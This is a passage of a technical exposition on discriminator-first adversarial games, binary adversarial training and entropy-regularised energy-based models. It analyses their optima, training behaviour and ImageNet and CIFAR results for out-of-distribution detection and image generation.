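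Data and outliers can receive the same score even without the logarithms in U. This happens in the energy-based game of Dai and colleagues, where the energy function c also moves first, if the extra term K is left out. The generator responds by placing all its probability mass where c is lowest, so the payoff cannot exceed 0. A constant energy achieves 0 and is therefore optimal. The logarithms in U do fix the level of the score, since D must be 1/2 on the data, whereas any constant energy is optimal in this game.

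The entropy term removes the tie, so a constant energy is no longer optimal. Substituting the generator's best reply, exp(−c(x))/Z, into the payoff gives the average log-probability of the data under that density, so the game becomes maximum-likelihood training. In the three-input example, a constant energy spreads the generator evenly over A, B and C, for a payoff of −log 3, or about −1.099. Energies of −log 0.7 at A and −log 0.3 at B, with a very high energy at C, raise the payoff to about −0.611. This game requires an entropy estimate, which the discriminator-first game of Yin and colleagues does not need.

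### Two games with the same value

Moving second can never hurt a player, because the second player knows what the first has done. For any discriminator D and any distribution p,

(min over p′ of U(D, p′)) ≤ U(D, p) ≤ (max over D′ of U(D′, p)).

The left side is the value D secures by committing first, and the right side is the value it gets when p commits first. Maximizing the left side over D and minimizing the right side over p shows that the maximin value is at most the minimax value. Here the two are equal. Goodfellow et al. (2014) found in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced GANs, that the generator-first game has value −log 4, the same value as in Proposition 1.

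Yin and colleagues (2020) cite John von Neumann's minimax theorem as a general reason to expect this. Under the theorem, the two values are equal when a continuous payoff is concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's choice. U is concave in D because log D and log(1 − D) are both concave. It is linear in p_T, and therefore convex, because an average is linear in the probabilities. We don't need to check the theorem's technical conditions here because calculating both values directly shows that they are equal.

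Because the values are equal, neither order gives either player an advantage in payoff. The games also share their Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither player can do better by changing alone. Suppose the generator matches the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 on A, B and C. This pair is a solution of the generator-first game, because the generator has committed and the discriminator has made one of its best replies. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a generator free to move again could shift to C and lower the payoff from −1.386 to −2.996. At a Nash equilibrium with an unrestricted generator, the discriminator's output must therefore be at most 1/2 everywhere, both in a GAN and in the discriminator-first game.

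When the generator commits first, it has to match the data exactly, because the discriminator would exploit any mismatch. The discriminator only has to be right where data or generated samples exist. When the discriminator commits first, it has to keep its output at or below 1/2 on every input, but the adversary need not resemble the data. For example, if the discriminator outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, putting everything on A is a best reply for the adversary. The discriminator could then improve its payoff from −1.386 to −1.152 by lowering A to 0.412 and raising B to 1, so this pair is not a Nash equilibrium either. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator matches the data and the discriminator stays at or below 1/2 everywhere, so the constant discriminator can still be part of one.

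The supplement by Yin and colleagues lists the GAN discriminator as undefined outside the support and the discriminator-first solution as at most 1/2 there. This is correct for the two games as played in sequence. High values of D on outliers can still lower the discriminator's payoff in the GAN game, however, because a generator that can reach those outliers and move again will produce samples there.

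In the abstract of the original GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues describe the solution as unique, with D equal to 1/2 everywhere. In the proof, they note that D does not need to be defined outside the supports of the data and the generator. The two statements agree if the data have positive density everywhere. Otherwise, D = 1/2 everywhere is only one of many solutions, and it cannot distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from data. Their convergence proof shows that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution improves in small enough steps. It does not constrain D outside the two supports.

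Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a real generator network can represent only a limited family of distributions. If no setting of its parameters produces C, the discriminator can rate C at 0.9 without penalty, so it can be a bad detector even at a Nash equilibrium of that restricted game. Real generators are also limited in how they move. In the two-dimensional GAN simulations of Yin and colleagues, the cloud of generated points matched the data while D stayed high in distant parts of the square. An unrestricted generator would have jumped there, but the cloud could only take small steps uphill. Once it matched the data, D was close to flat around it, so there was little gradient to move its points toward a distant peak.

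### Goodfellow's remark on swapping min and max

Ordinary GAN training follows neither order strictly. It updates the two networks alternately or simultaneously, without fully training either one before updating the other. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) suggests that this explains mode collapse, in which the generator maps many noise inputs to the same output or to a few similar ones.

Goodfellow's argument starts with the difference between the minimax and maximin solutions. In min over G of max over D, the best generator reproduces the data distribution. When the order is swapped, the generator is optimized in the inner loop, and its best response is to map every noise value to the one input that the discriminator rates as most likely to be real. Simultaneous gradient descent does not clearly favour either order. Goodfellow writes that practitioners use it hoping that it will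 behave like min max, "but it often behaves like max min". He illustrates this with a simulation by Metz and colleagues in which the data form several clusters. The generator produces one cluster at a time and moves to another when the discriminator learns to reject it.

In their 2020 paper, Yin and colleagues objected to this passage. They wrote that people seemed to misunderstand how the solutions of the two problems differ, and that this had led to a false impression that the GAN algorithm could solve the maximin problem.

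The objection is only partly fair. Goodfellow states that the two solutions differ, but his subject is the generator's tendency to collapse, and he does not claim that GAN training produces the discriminator described by Proposition 1. His account of the inner loop is accurate for a discriminator with a single highest point, such as the one that outputs 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, where the generator's best reply is to put all its probability on A. It is not accurate for the exact maximin solution, where D is 1/2 on all the data. The generator may still collapse there, but it would score equally well by matching the data.

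Yin and colleagues have the stronger case on the discriminator. D is guaranteed to be at most 1/2 everywhere only if the adversary finds the global maximum of every discriminator that training produces. Training that resembles max min only in that the generator chases peaks is not enough. The generator pushes down the peaks it visits, but it may never visit others, and the discriminator may raise old peaks again once the generator has left.

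GAN training tends to do the opposite. The algorithm of Goodfellow and colleagues updates the discriminator k times for each generator update, to keep the discriminator close to its best reply, though they used k = 1 in their experiments. They warn that the generator may collapse if it is trained too far without updating the discriminator. The discriminator-first game calls for roughly this kind of long training against a fixed discriminator, since a collapsed adversary has at least found a peak that needs lowering. Collapse is a failure when the goal is to generate varied images, but it is useful for detection, provided that different contrastive samples find different peaks.

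Unrolled GANs give some evidence that the order of play matters in practice. Metz and colleagues let the generator account for several future learning steps of the discriminator, which brings training closer to the generator-first game. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, unrolling ten or fewer steps noticeably reduced the loss of clusters, although fully optimising the discriminator takes tens of thousands. Nobody had scaled the method to ImageNet when he wrote. The experiment concerned what the generator produces, so it is indirect evidence about the discriminator's values on outliers.

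An exercise in the tutorial also shows that having the same value for both orders of play does not guarantee that training converges. One player chooses a number x to minimise the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, and both orders of play have the value 0. If both players follow their gradients at the same time in infinitesimally small steps, x and y circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With larger steps, they can spiral outwards. Proposition 1 likewise describes the best discriminator without showing that a given training procedure will find it.

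### An adversary with limited reach

Training for robustness usually limits how far each outlier can move, so the adversary cannot reach every input. In their 2020 appendix, Yin and colleagues analyse this with a single region S. The adversary may move its samples anywhere inside S but not outside it. Let b be the share of the data that lies in S.

Outside S the discriminator meets only real data, so its best value on those data is 1. Inside S, the adversary puts everything at D's highest value there, α. The discriminator's best choice for the data inside S is that same value, which makes the payoff

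b log α + log(1 − α).

Setting the derivative, b/α − 1/(1 − α), to zero gives α = b/(1 + b). Elsewhere in S, D may take any value up to α. On inputs outside both S and the data, the payoff does not constrain D.

If a quarter of the data lies in S, then b = 0.25 and α = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The discriminator outputs 0.2 on that quarter, 1 on the rest of the data, and at most 0.2 on the outliers in S. The table compares this case with regions that contain all or none of the data. The last column gives the lowest AUROC that the optimal solution allows when every outlier is in S.

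| Share of data in S | D on data in S | D on outliers in S | D on data outside S | Payoff | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (b = 1) | 0.5 | At most 0.5 | No such data | −1.386 | 0.5 |
| A quarter (b = 0.25) | 0.2 | At most 0.2 | 1 | −0.626 | 0.875 |
| None (b = 0) | No such data | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When S covers the whole support, Proposition 1 holds again, including its constant solution, but only inside S. When S contains no data, the optimal solution separates perfectly, with 1 on all the data and 0 throughout S. Ties become possible once the adversary can reach some of the data. With b = 0.25, AUROC is lowest, at 0.875, if every outlier in S scores exactly 0.2. The outliers then rank below three quarters of the data and tie with the rest. FPR95 can still be 1, because accepting 95% of the data means accepting every outlier.

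A small region thus gives a strict separation but covers few outliers. Outside S, an input that is not data can have any score up to 1. If S covers all the data but not the whole input space, every in-distribution input scores 1/2, and an outlier outside S can score higher than all of them. If S contains no data, in-distribution inputs score 1, so an outlier outside S can at most tie with them.

Yin and colleagues associate the case where S contains no data with the small limits common in research on robust classifiers, such as a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe the resulting discriminator as robust within S, but recommend training against a larger region because an attacker who can change an image further without changing what it shows may find a high value of D. Enlarging S to include data lowers the score of those data from 1 to b/(1 + b),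 which is at most 1/2.

Giving all the outliers a single shared region simplifies what PGD does. In actual training, each outlier has its own neighbourhood and cannot move across all of S. Suppose the inputs A and B again have data probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, half of the outliers start beside B and can reach it, and the other half start at C and cannot leave. At most half of the outliers can then be at B, so the discriminator's best value there is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375. With a shared region containing B, C and the starting points beside B, all the outliers could move to B, and the best value would be 0.3/1.3, or 0.231.

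The difference matters most at C, which can score as high as 0.231 in the shared region and tie with B. With separate neighbourhoods, half of the contrastive samples are always at C, so the discriminator must give C a score of 0. Limiting movement can therefore force the discriminator to reject outliers that are stuck far from the data, even though the unlimited game would let them score as high as the data.

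## How is a discriminator-first model trained?

PGD only approximates the perfect adversary of Proposition 1, so training runs it from many starting points and starts a new search after every update of D. The method developed from a defence for image classifiers.

### From class detectors to a single discriminator

In 2020, Yin, Kolouri and Rohde presented a defence called generative adversarial training at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Despite the name, it has no generator. As Yin and colleagues describe it, every class has its own detector, a network D that separates real images of that class from altered images of all the other classes. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a dog until the classifier calls it a cat. The cat detector has trained on altered dogs, so it can reject the image. Each detector maximises

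(average over images of its class of log D(x)) + (average over other images x of log(1 − max D(x′))),

where the maximum runs over every x′ within a radius ε of x, and PGD approximates it.

When researchers used PGD to raise a detector's output with no limit on how much the image could change, the result looked like an image of the detector's class. This suggested that the detector had learned the distribution of its class, and Yin and colleagues tried to explain why. They removed the radius, which is the limit on the change, from the objective, turning it into the discriminator-first game. For OOD detection, they also took the real images from a whole dataset and the images to alter from an auxiliary dataset, a large collection of other images.

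This method is called binary adversarial training. Yin and colleagues (2022) used 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary dataset when the real data were CIFAR-10, and ImageNet when the real data were faces, cats or churches at 256 by 256 pixels.

### The algorithm

Training repeats four steps, where f is the logit of D, λ is the step size and K is now the number of steps in the search:

1. Draw equal numbers of images from the real data and the auxiliary dataset.
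2. Move each auxiliary image uphill K times by x ← x + λ ∇xf(x) / ‖∇xf(x)‖.
3. Update the parameters of D once, to increase the average of log D(x) over the real images plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over the moved images.
4. Return to step 1 with new images.

The second step is PGD without the projection. It doesn't need one, because the step size already limits how far an image can go. Dividing a gradient by its own length leaves a vector of length 1, so each step has length λ. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the start x0 and the end xK is at most the sum of the steps:

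‖xK − x0‖ ≤ ‖x1 − x0‖ + … + ‖xK − xK−1‖ = λK.

An image moves a distance of λK only if all its steps point the same way. With λ = 0.1 and K = 10, it moves a Euclidean distance of at most 1, or about 0.018 per colour value if the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. So although the adversary in Proposition 1 is unlimited, in practice it can move an image only up to a maximum distance, which grows with K.

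The adversary takes K steps for each update of the discriminator D, whereas the GAN algorithm allows extra updates of the discriminator. The contrastive samples start from a new batch of auxiliary images each time, so they can reach peaks in many places at once.

### How training removes false peaks

A network with random initial weights usually has many local maxima away from the data. A gradient search tends to stop at a nearby maximum, which may not be the highest. Yin and colleagues found in simulations that alternating between search and update makes up for this, because each update lowers D at the points where the search stopped.

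Suppose the inputs are points on a line, the data lie between 0 and 1, and D has false peaks at 3 and 6. Auxiliary points that start at 2.5 and 3.8 climb to 3, and one that starts at 5.5 climbs to 6. The update then lowers D at 3 and 6 and raises it on the data. After enough rounds, the peak at 3 is gone, and a point that starts at 2.5 climbs to the data instead. The point that starts at 5.5 may then stop at a smaller peak at 4.5, but later updates lower that peak too. Eventually all the points reach the data, where the real samples push D up and the contrastive samples push it down. If real and contrastive samples are equally dense there, these effects cancel at D = 1/2, the value in Proposition 1.

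Plots of the first few rounds of the 2020 two-dimensional simulation show this pattern. The contrastive samples gathered on the peaks of D, D fell there, and the next samples gathered elsewhere. The plotted values of D ranged only from 0.5129 to 0.5134, so the peaks were very shallow. The samples could still climb them quickly because a normalised step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

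Yin and colleagues also tried to prove that the process ends with no false peaks left. In Proposition 2, they assume that the discriminator has sufficient capacity and that the auxiliary data has positive density everywhere outside the support of the real data. Each false peak then has a neighbourhood from which gradient ascent leads to the peak. Auxiliary samples keep landing in that neighbourhood, so repeated updates lower the peak until it disappears. An update may create new peaks elsewhere, but they argue that this cannot go on forever, because the integral of D outside the support is finite and so cannot decrease infinitely many times.

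That last step is not sound. A finite quantity can decrease infinitely often by ever smaller amounts, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The proof also assumes that raising D on the data leaves D unchanged everywhere else, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs. Yin and colleagues first call the disappearance of the peaks a conjecture, which is more accurate. The simulations support it for auxiliary data spread over the whole square. When the auxiliary data started in one corner, some peaks survived because no sample reached them.

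### Raising K gradually

If K, the number of steps, is small, samples cannot reach distant peaks. A large K takes a lot of compute because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and any steps after a sample reaches a peak are wasted.

Yin and colleagues therefore raise K during training. At K = 0 the auxiliary images stay unchanged, and D is an ordinary two-class classifier. At K = 1 each image takes one step before the update, and each later stage lets the images move up to λ farther. In an ablation with CIFAR-10 as the real data, training with K rising from 0 to 10 took 11 hours 40 minutes, while the same number of updates with K fixed at 10 took 18 hours 40 minutes. If the stages were equally long, the rising schedule averaged five search steps per update instead of ten, which would halve the time spent on the search but not on updating D. This is consistent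 with the total saving of 37.5%. Yin and colleagues report that the rising schedule also converged faster.

The final K also limits overfitting. An exact solution for a finite training set could score every new photograph below the training images, but the search produces one only if the auxiliary samples can reach the training images. Stopping at a moderate K prevents them from getting that far. For detection, Yin and colleagues used a final K of 5 with CIFAR-10 as the real data and 45 with SVHN.

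A longer search improves image generation. To generate an image, the model starts from an auxiliary image and follows the gradient of D uphill, as the attack does. In 2022, Yin and colleagues measured the results on CIFAR-10 with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network computes for generated and real images. FID, for which lower is better, improved as they raised the fixed K from 5 to 15 and then to 25. Raising K from 0 to 25 during training reached good scores sooner than keeping it at 25 throughout.

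### The gradient beside maximum likelihood

With f as the negative energy, the earlier maximum-likelihood gradient becomes

(average of ∇θf over data) − (average of ∇θf over model samples).

Binary adversarial training follows the gradient of its own payoff instead. Since D = sigmoid(f), the derivative of log D with respect to f is 1 − sigmoid(f), and the derivative of log(1 − D) is −sigmoid(f). The chain rule then gives

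(average over data of (1 − sigmoid(f)) ∇θf) − (average over contrastive samples of sigmoid(f) ∇θf).

Both gradients raise f on data and lower it on contrastive samples. The difference is that binary adversarial training multiplies each sample's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1:

| Logit f | Factor for a real image | Factor for a contrastive image | Either image in maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
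| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1 |

A real image with a logit of 5 barely affects the update because it already scores as familiar, while a contrastive image with the same logit counts almost in full. Once f is large and positive on the data and large and negative on the contrastive samples, both weighting factors are close to zero and f stops growing. The maximum-likelihood gradient has nothing that limits f in this way.

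The same factors explain why the model learns the support and not the density. Suppose the contrastive samples match the data distribution exactly. The maximum-likelihood gradient is then zero whatever the values of f, so f can remain equal to the log-density. The gradient of binary adversarial training becomes

average over data of (1 − 2 sigmoid(f)) ∇θf.

Yin and colleagues point out that this vanishes only when sigmoid(f) is 1/2 on the whole support. They assume the network is flexible enough that contributions from different inputs do not cancel.

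In the earlier example, inputs A and B have data probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If f equals the log-density, sigmoid(f) is 0.7/1.7, or 0.412, at A and 0.3/1.3, or 0.231, at B. Multiplying 1 − 2 sigmoid(f) by each input's probability gives an upward push of 0.124 at A and 0.162 at B. The logit of the rarer input, B, rises faster, and both logits keep rising until they reach 0, where they no longer reflect the difference in density.

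Even without these factors, PGD samples would not follow the model's density. In the long run, the noise in Langevin sampling makes the number of samples in each region proportional to the model's density, whereas PGD moves every sample towards a peak. Yin and colleagues call PGD a non-convergent sampler of the model and describe the whole procedure as approximate maximum likelihood. That describes the updates fairly, but the procedure and maximum likelihood have different target energies.

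However, normalised steps are easier to control. If training multiplies f by ten, the gradient term in a Langevin step moves a sample ten times as far, which can disrupt training. The PGD path stays the same because it depends only on the gradient's direction, which has not changed.

### A test with the unscaled gradient

Yin and colleagues tested whether the factors cause the stability. They kept the PGD search and the rising K but updated D with the plain maximum-likelihood gradient, which increases the difference between f's average on data and its average on contrastive samples. Even at a learning rate of 0.000001, the difference rose quickly and eventually exceeded the largest number the computer could represent.

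This result is unsurprising because the search takes normalised steps. Suppose the contrastive samples end up, on average, one unit of f below the data. Multiplying f by ten raises the difference to ten units without changing where the samples go, so the network can increase its objective without limit by scaling up f. With the logarithms, the objective can never exceed zero, and the gain from further scaling shrinks towards zero. The experiment shows that PGD samples need the logarithmic objective or some other limit on f. Yin and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic objective would stabilise a model trained with Langevin samples.

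### When training fails

A falling loss can mean that the adversary has stopped working. Yin and colleagues compared two step sizes on CIFAR-10. With λ = 0.1, the loss of D rose as K increased, and by K = 54, D could no longer separate the contrastive samples from the data (AUROC of about 0.5). The theory predicts this because even the best discriminator does no better than guessing against an adversary that can reach the data. The longer search also made it harder for D to separate unmodified auxiliary images from real ones.

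With λ = 0.6, the loss fell quickly towards zero as K rose from 0 to 2. D separated the contrastive samples from the data perfectly but could no longer separate unmodified auxiliary images from the data, which made it useless as a detector despite its low training loss. The generated samples improved with K at λ = 0.1, but not at λ = 0.6.

The step size matters because a normalised step does not get shorter near the top of a peak, so a sample can keep overshooting it. Suppose D has a peak at 0 on a line. With a step size of 0.6, a sample at 0.25 jumps to −0.35, then back to 0.25, and repeats this forever. With a step size of 0.1, it ends up alternating between 0.05 and −0.05. In an image, overshooting plausibly leaves a visible noise pattern, and D can then learn to reject the pattern without learning anything about the auxiliary image underneath.

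The second failure appeared in 2022 on CelebA-HQ, a set of portraits at 256 by 256 pixels. Yin and colleagues found that D classified real and contrastive images with 100% accuracy after a few hundred updates. The contrastive images had no visible facial features, and on average they had moved only a small fraction of the maximum distance λK. Since each step has a fixed length, most of their steps must have cancelled out.

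Yin and colleagues attribute this to a few low-level features that happen to distinguish the two sets of images. D can use these features to reject every contrastive sample, but their gradients do not lead the search towards faces. They believe the failure has the same root cause as mode collapse in GANs, although the symptoms differ. The two factors in the training gradient probably make recovery harder. When D classifies every image correctly and with high confidence, both factors are near zero, so training barely changes D.

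The cure was the R1 gradient penalty, which researchers had developed for GANs. It adds to the loss a multiple of

average over real images of ‖∇xf(x)‖².

The penalty discourages D from changing sharply in response to small changes in a real image, and so from relying on a few sensitive features. On CelebA-HQ with K = 30, a penalty weight of 30 prevented the failure that occurred without the penalty. Yin and colleagues saw no other instability in these experiments.

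### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, extended the method to classifiers. The work appeared at ICLR in 2026 as *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, by Yin et al. As in JEM, the energy E(x) is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's logits f1, f2 and so on. The loss is the sum of three averages:

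- over labelled training images, −log p(y | x_adv), where x_adv is a version of x that PGD has altered within a small radius to make the classifier err
- over training images, −log sigmoid(−E(x))
- over contrastive samples, −log(1 − sigmoid(−E(x))).

The first term is ordinary adversarial training for a robust classifier. The other two are binary adversarial training with −E in place of f. PGD is therefore used both to alter training images slightly to attack the classifier and to alter auxiliary images much more to find low energies.

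In an appendix, Yin and colleagues derive the best logits, assuming that PGD finds the lowest energy and that network capacity and data are unlimited. Proposition 1 then gives sigmoid(−E(x)) = 1/2 on the support, so E(x) = 0 and the exponentials of the logits sum to 1. The best logits are therefore fy(x) = log p(y | x). If a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, its logits are −0.105 and −2.303. The energy is 0 for this photograph and for every other one on the support, however common or rare, so it still contains no information about density.

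#### Dropping the R1 penalty

Dual Adversarial Training omits the R1 penalty because the penalty constrains the network directly and has a weight that needs tuning. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training of the classifier already has the same effect. In their conference slides, they base this argument on a 2020 result by Roth and colleagues, which treats adversarial training as a penalty on the largest singular value of the Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all the logits with respect to all the pixels, and its largest singular value measures how fast the logits can change together when the image changes. No single logit's gradient can be longer than this value, and neither can the energy's gradient, because it is, apart from its sign, an average of the logits' gradients weighted by the class probabilities.

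The argument has a gap when applied to the energy. Adding the same function c(x) to every logit changes the energy but not the classification loss, even on altered images. It also adds ∇ₓc(x) to the gradient of −E. This term can be any size, so the classification loss alone cannot bound that gradient.

The experiment is better evidence. Over about 3,200 updates, R1 stayed within bounds when the classifier trained on altered images but exploded when it trained on unaltered ones. This is plausibly because the energy and the class probabilities depend on the same internal features, so making the classifier less sensitive also smooths the energy.

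#### Training in two stages

Separately, if batch normalisation stays active while the energy terms are in the loss, the losses oscillate and training fails to converge. Yin and colleagues do not explain the cause in detail. A likely contributor is that an image's energy then depends on the other images in its batch, the same dependence that made DisCoPatch's scores change so much with batch size.

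They solve this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, they train the network only as a robust classifier, with batch normalisation working as usual. In the second, they add the energy terms and freeze the stored means and standard deviations, so that each image again has one energy. Networks that use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image, don't need this change. The first stage is the same as standard adversarial training, so an existing robust classifier can replace it. According to Yin and colleagues, the full procedure takes 1.05 to 1.56 times as much computation as standard adversarial training.

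The two parts of the loss also use training images augmented to different degrees, for example by cropping or recolouring. Strong augmentation makes a classifier more robust, so the classification term uses it. The energy terms use milder changes because strong augmentation would train the energy function to score distorted images as part of the data.

#### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues built an auxiliary dataset from Open Images, a large labelled collection. They chose images whose labels did not match any ImageNet class and used 300,000 of them for training. The table gives results before and after the second stage. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly after an attack that can move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 3.

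| Network | Search steps | Accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after | FID, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) | 15 | 64.91% → 61.31% | 39.96% → 39.96% | 15.12 → 6.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 64.91% → 55.96% | 39.96% → 37.14% | 15.12 → 5.28 |
| WRN-50-4 (223 million) | 30 | 71.25% → 64.45% | 45.86% → 45.84% | 37.33 → 6.23 |
| WRN-50-4 | 65 | 71.25% → 58.78% | 45.86% → 40.74% | 37.33 → 4.94 |
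| ConvNeXt-L (198 million) | 110 | 78.25% → 75.78% | 33.38% → 56.40% | 44.46 → 3.29 |

The FID of 3.29 at 256 by 256 pixels is about the same as the 3.30 of VAR-d16, a specialised image generator with 310 million parameters. Longer searches improved the images but lowered classification accuracy for both networks tested at two search lengths. The large gain in robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-L is partly because that network had initially trained against an attack that limits the change to each pixel value rather than the Euclidean length of the whole change. The other two networks had no such mismatch, and their robust accuracy stayed the same or fell.

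Training was also repeatable. Yin and colleagues trained with three random seeds on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and report that no run diverged. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 9.07 with a standard deviation of 0.03. All four of Knopov's JEM runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, though Knopov used a different network and training set-up.

Most of these image scores measure images generated using the class logits, not the energy that would serve as an OOD score. To generate a cat, the search increases the cat logit. When it increases −E instead, without choosing a class, FID worsens from 9.07 to 20.57 on CIFAR-10 and, for a small model, from 6.64 to 18.67 on ImageNet. The 2022 model, which used no class labels, had an FID of 13.21 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because the networks and sampling settings differ, but it gives no sign that the energy itself models the data better than before.

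The search can also start from uniform noise, which removes the need for an auxiliary dataset. Starting from real pictures gives better images but leaves traces of the original backgrounds in them. On CIFAR-10, Yin et al. report an FID of 7.57 when starting from 80 Million Tiny Images and 13.72 when starting from noise.

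## What if the energy function is trained against a learned generator?

Binary adversarial training starts a new gradient search for every contrastive sample. A generator can produce a sample in a single pass, and it retains what it learned in earlier updates. Ordinary GANs also train a discriminator against a generator, but their objective does not determine the discriminator's output on many outliers. Adding an entropy term, which rewards the generator for varied output, makes the training approximate maximum likelihood. The energy should then reflect the density of the data and not only its support.

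Dai and colleagues reached this result in 2017 by fixing a flaw in the energy-based GAN. Later methods derive it from the likelihood instead. The derivation also shows what can go wrong when the generator is imperfect, as all real generators are.

### A bound on the likelihood

The average log-probability of the data under an energy-based model is −(average of E over data) − log Z. To avoid computing Z, let q be the distribution of the generator's output, and multiply and divide by q(x) inside the integral:

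log Z = log ∫ q(x) · [exp(−E(x)) / q(x)] dx.

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average over q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so

log Z ≥ −(average of E over q) + H(q),

where H(q), the entropy of q, is the average of −log q(x) over samples from q. Substituting this into the log-probability gives

log-likelihood ≤ −(average of E over data) + (average of E over q) − H(q).

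The difference between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), the average over q of log q(x) − log p(x), where p is the model's own density. It is zero only when q equals p. Minimising the right-hand side over q therefore gives the exact log-likelihood, and maximising the result over E is maximum-likelihood training. The whole game is

max over E, min over q of: (average of E over q) − (average of E over data) − H(q).

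For a fixed generator, the gradient for the energy function is the likelihood gradient with generated samples in place of Langevin samples.

### Maximin or minimax?

Song and Kingma call this a maximin objective. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounds all around*, call the same game minimax. They minimise a loss, the negative log-likelihood, so every sign is reversed and the game becomes

min over E, max over q of: (average of E over data) − (average of E over q) + H(q).

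In both versions, the outer optimization is over the energy function, so the energy function is chosen first and the generator is then optimized against it. Both formulas therefore describe a discriminator-first game, whatever a paper calls it. In the standard GAN analysis, the outer optimization is over the generator.

In practice, training follows this order only loosely. In *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*, Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019) update the energy function five times for each generator update. To follow the bound, they would instead train the generator close to its best response before each update of the energy function.

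### What the entropy term does

Suppose the only possible inputs are A, B and C, with energies 0, 1 and 2. Then Z = 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503, log Z is 0.408, and the model's probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The table compares three generators. Each generator's objective is to minimize its average energy minus its entropy, and the gap is the amount by which the bound exceeds the true log-likelihood with that generator.

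| Generator's probabilities for A, B, C | Average energy | Entropy | Energy minus entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.408 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 | 1.099 | −0.099 | 0.309 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.425 | 0.832 | −0.408 | 0 |

With the entropy term, the best generator reproduces the model's own probabilities. If the term were removed, the generator would only have to minimize average energy, so the best one would produce A, the input with the lowest energy, every time. Training would then raise the energy of A until another input had the lowest energy, and the generator would switch to producing that one.

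Many implementations multiply the entropy by a weight λ. The best generator is then proportional to exp(−E(x)/λ), and it matches the data when

E(x) = −λ log p_data(x) + constant.

In theory, a smaller weight compresses the energies without changing their order. In the earlier example of data on a line, the rare data has an energy about 4.6 higher than the common data. With λ = 0.0001, the difference is 0.00046, which a neural network could easily get wrong. The energy is then almost flat over the data, much as in a model that learns only the support, but inputs with no data density must still have a higher energy.

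The theory requires a weight of λ = 1, but smaller weights can produce better images. *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three weights on CIFAR-10 in one version of its own method. The FID of the generated images was 45.08 with λ = 1, 30.38 with 0.01 and 28.63 with 0.0001. The comparison doesn't measure detection, so the best weight for a detector could be different.

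### Estimating the entropy

Sampling from a generator is easy, but the density of its output is normally impractical to compute, and therefore so is its entropy. Invertible networks allow an exact calculation, but Song and Kingma note that requiring invertibility restricts the choice of generator.

#### Maximum Entropy Generators

Kumar and colleagues replace entropy with mutual information, a measure of how much an image x reveals about the noise z behind it:

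I(x, z) = H(x) − H(x given z).

They argue that the last term is zero because z determines x completely, so maximising the mutual information maximises the entropy. In 2025, Geng and colleagues pointed out that for continuous outputs this term is minus infinity, which makes the mutual information infinite, so they add a little Gaussian noise to every generated image. The last term is then the entropy of that noise, which is a finite constant, so maximising the mutual information does maximise the entropy.

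Kumar and colleagues estimate the mutual information by training a third network on pairs of images and noise vectors. In some pairs, the generator made the image from that vector, and in the others they shuffle the vectors. The network learns to tell the two kinds apart, and the generator's loss falls when the network succeeds. A generator that always produces the same image has a higher loss because its matched and shuffled pairs look alike.

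This discourages collapse, but it does not measure entropy. The training signal is based on a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Kumar and colleagues found to work better than the version that corresponds to mutual information. This divergence cannot exceed log 2, so once the third network recognises every matched pair, the generator gains nothing by spreading its output further, even if its entropy is still far below the model's.

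Kumar and colleagues also found that the energies diverged during training, so they penalised the squared slope of the energy at real images, the same penalty as R1. They took it from score matching, a method that fits an energy function through its slopes, but used only one of the two terms in the score matching objective.

They tested the generator on images that stack three handwritten digits as colour channels, and it produced all 1,000 possible combinations. With four digits it produced all 10,000, while a GAN with a different gradient penalty produced 9,538. The entropy term may not fully explain these results, because when Geng and colleagues repeated the three-digit test in 2021, a GAN with the R1-type penalty and no entropy term also produced all 1,000.

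#### VERA

Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues introduced VERA (variational entropy regularised approximate maximum likelihood) in *No MCMC for me* (2020). VERA also adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the generator's output. The distribution q is then a blend of Gaussian bumps, one around each G(z), and the slope of log q at an image x is the average of

(G(z) − x) / σ²

over the noise vectors z that could have produced x. Training the generator requires only the gradient of the entropy, not its value, and this slope is enough to compute that gradient. A fast variational approximation estimates which vectors z are likely for a given x.

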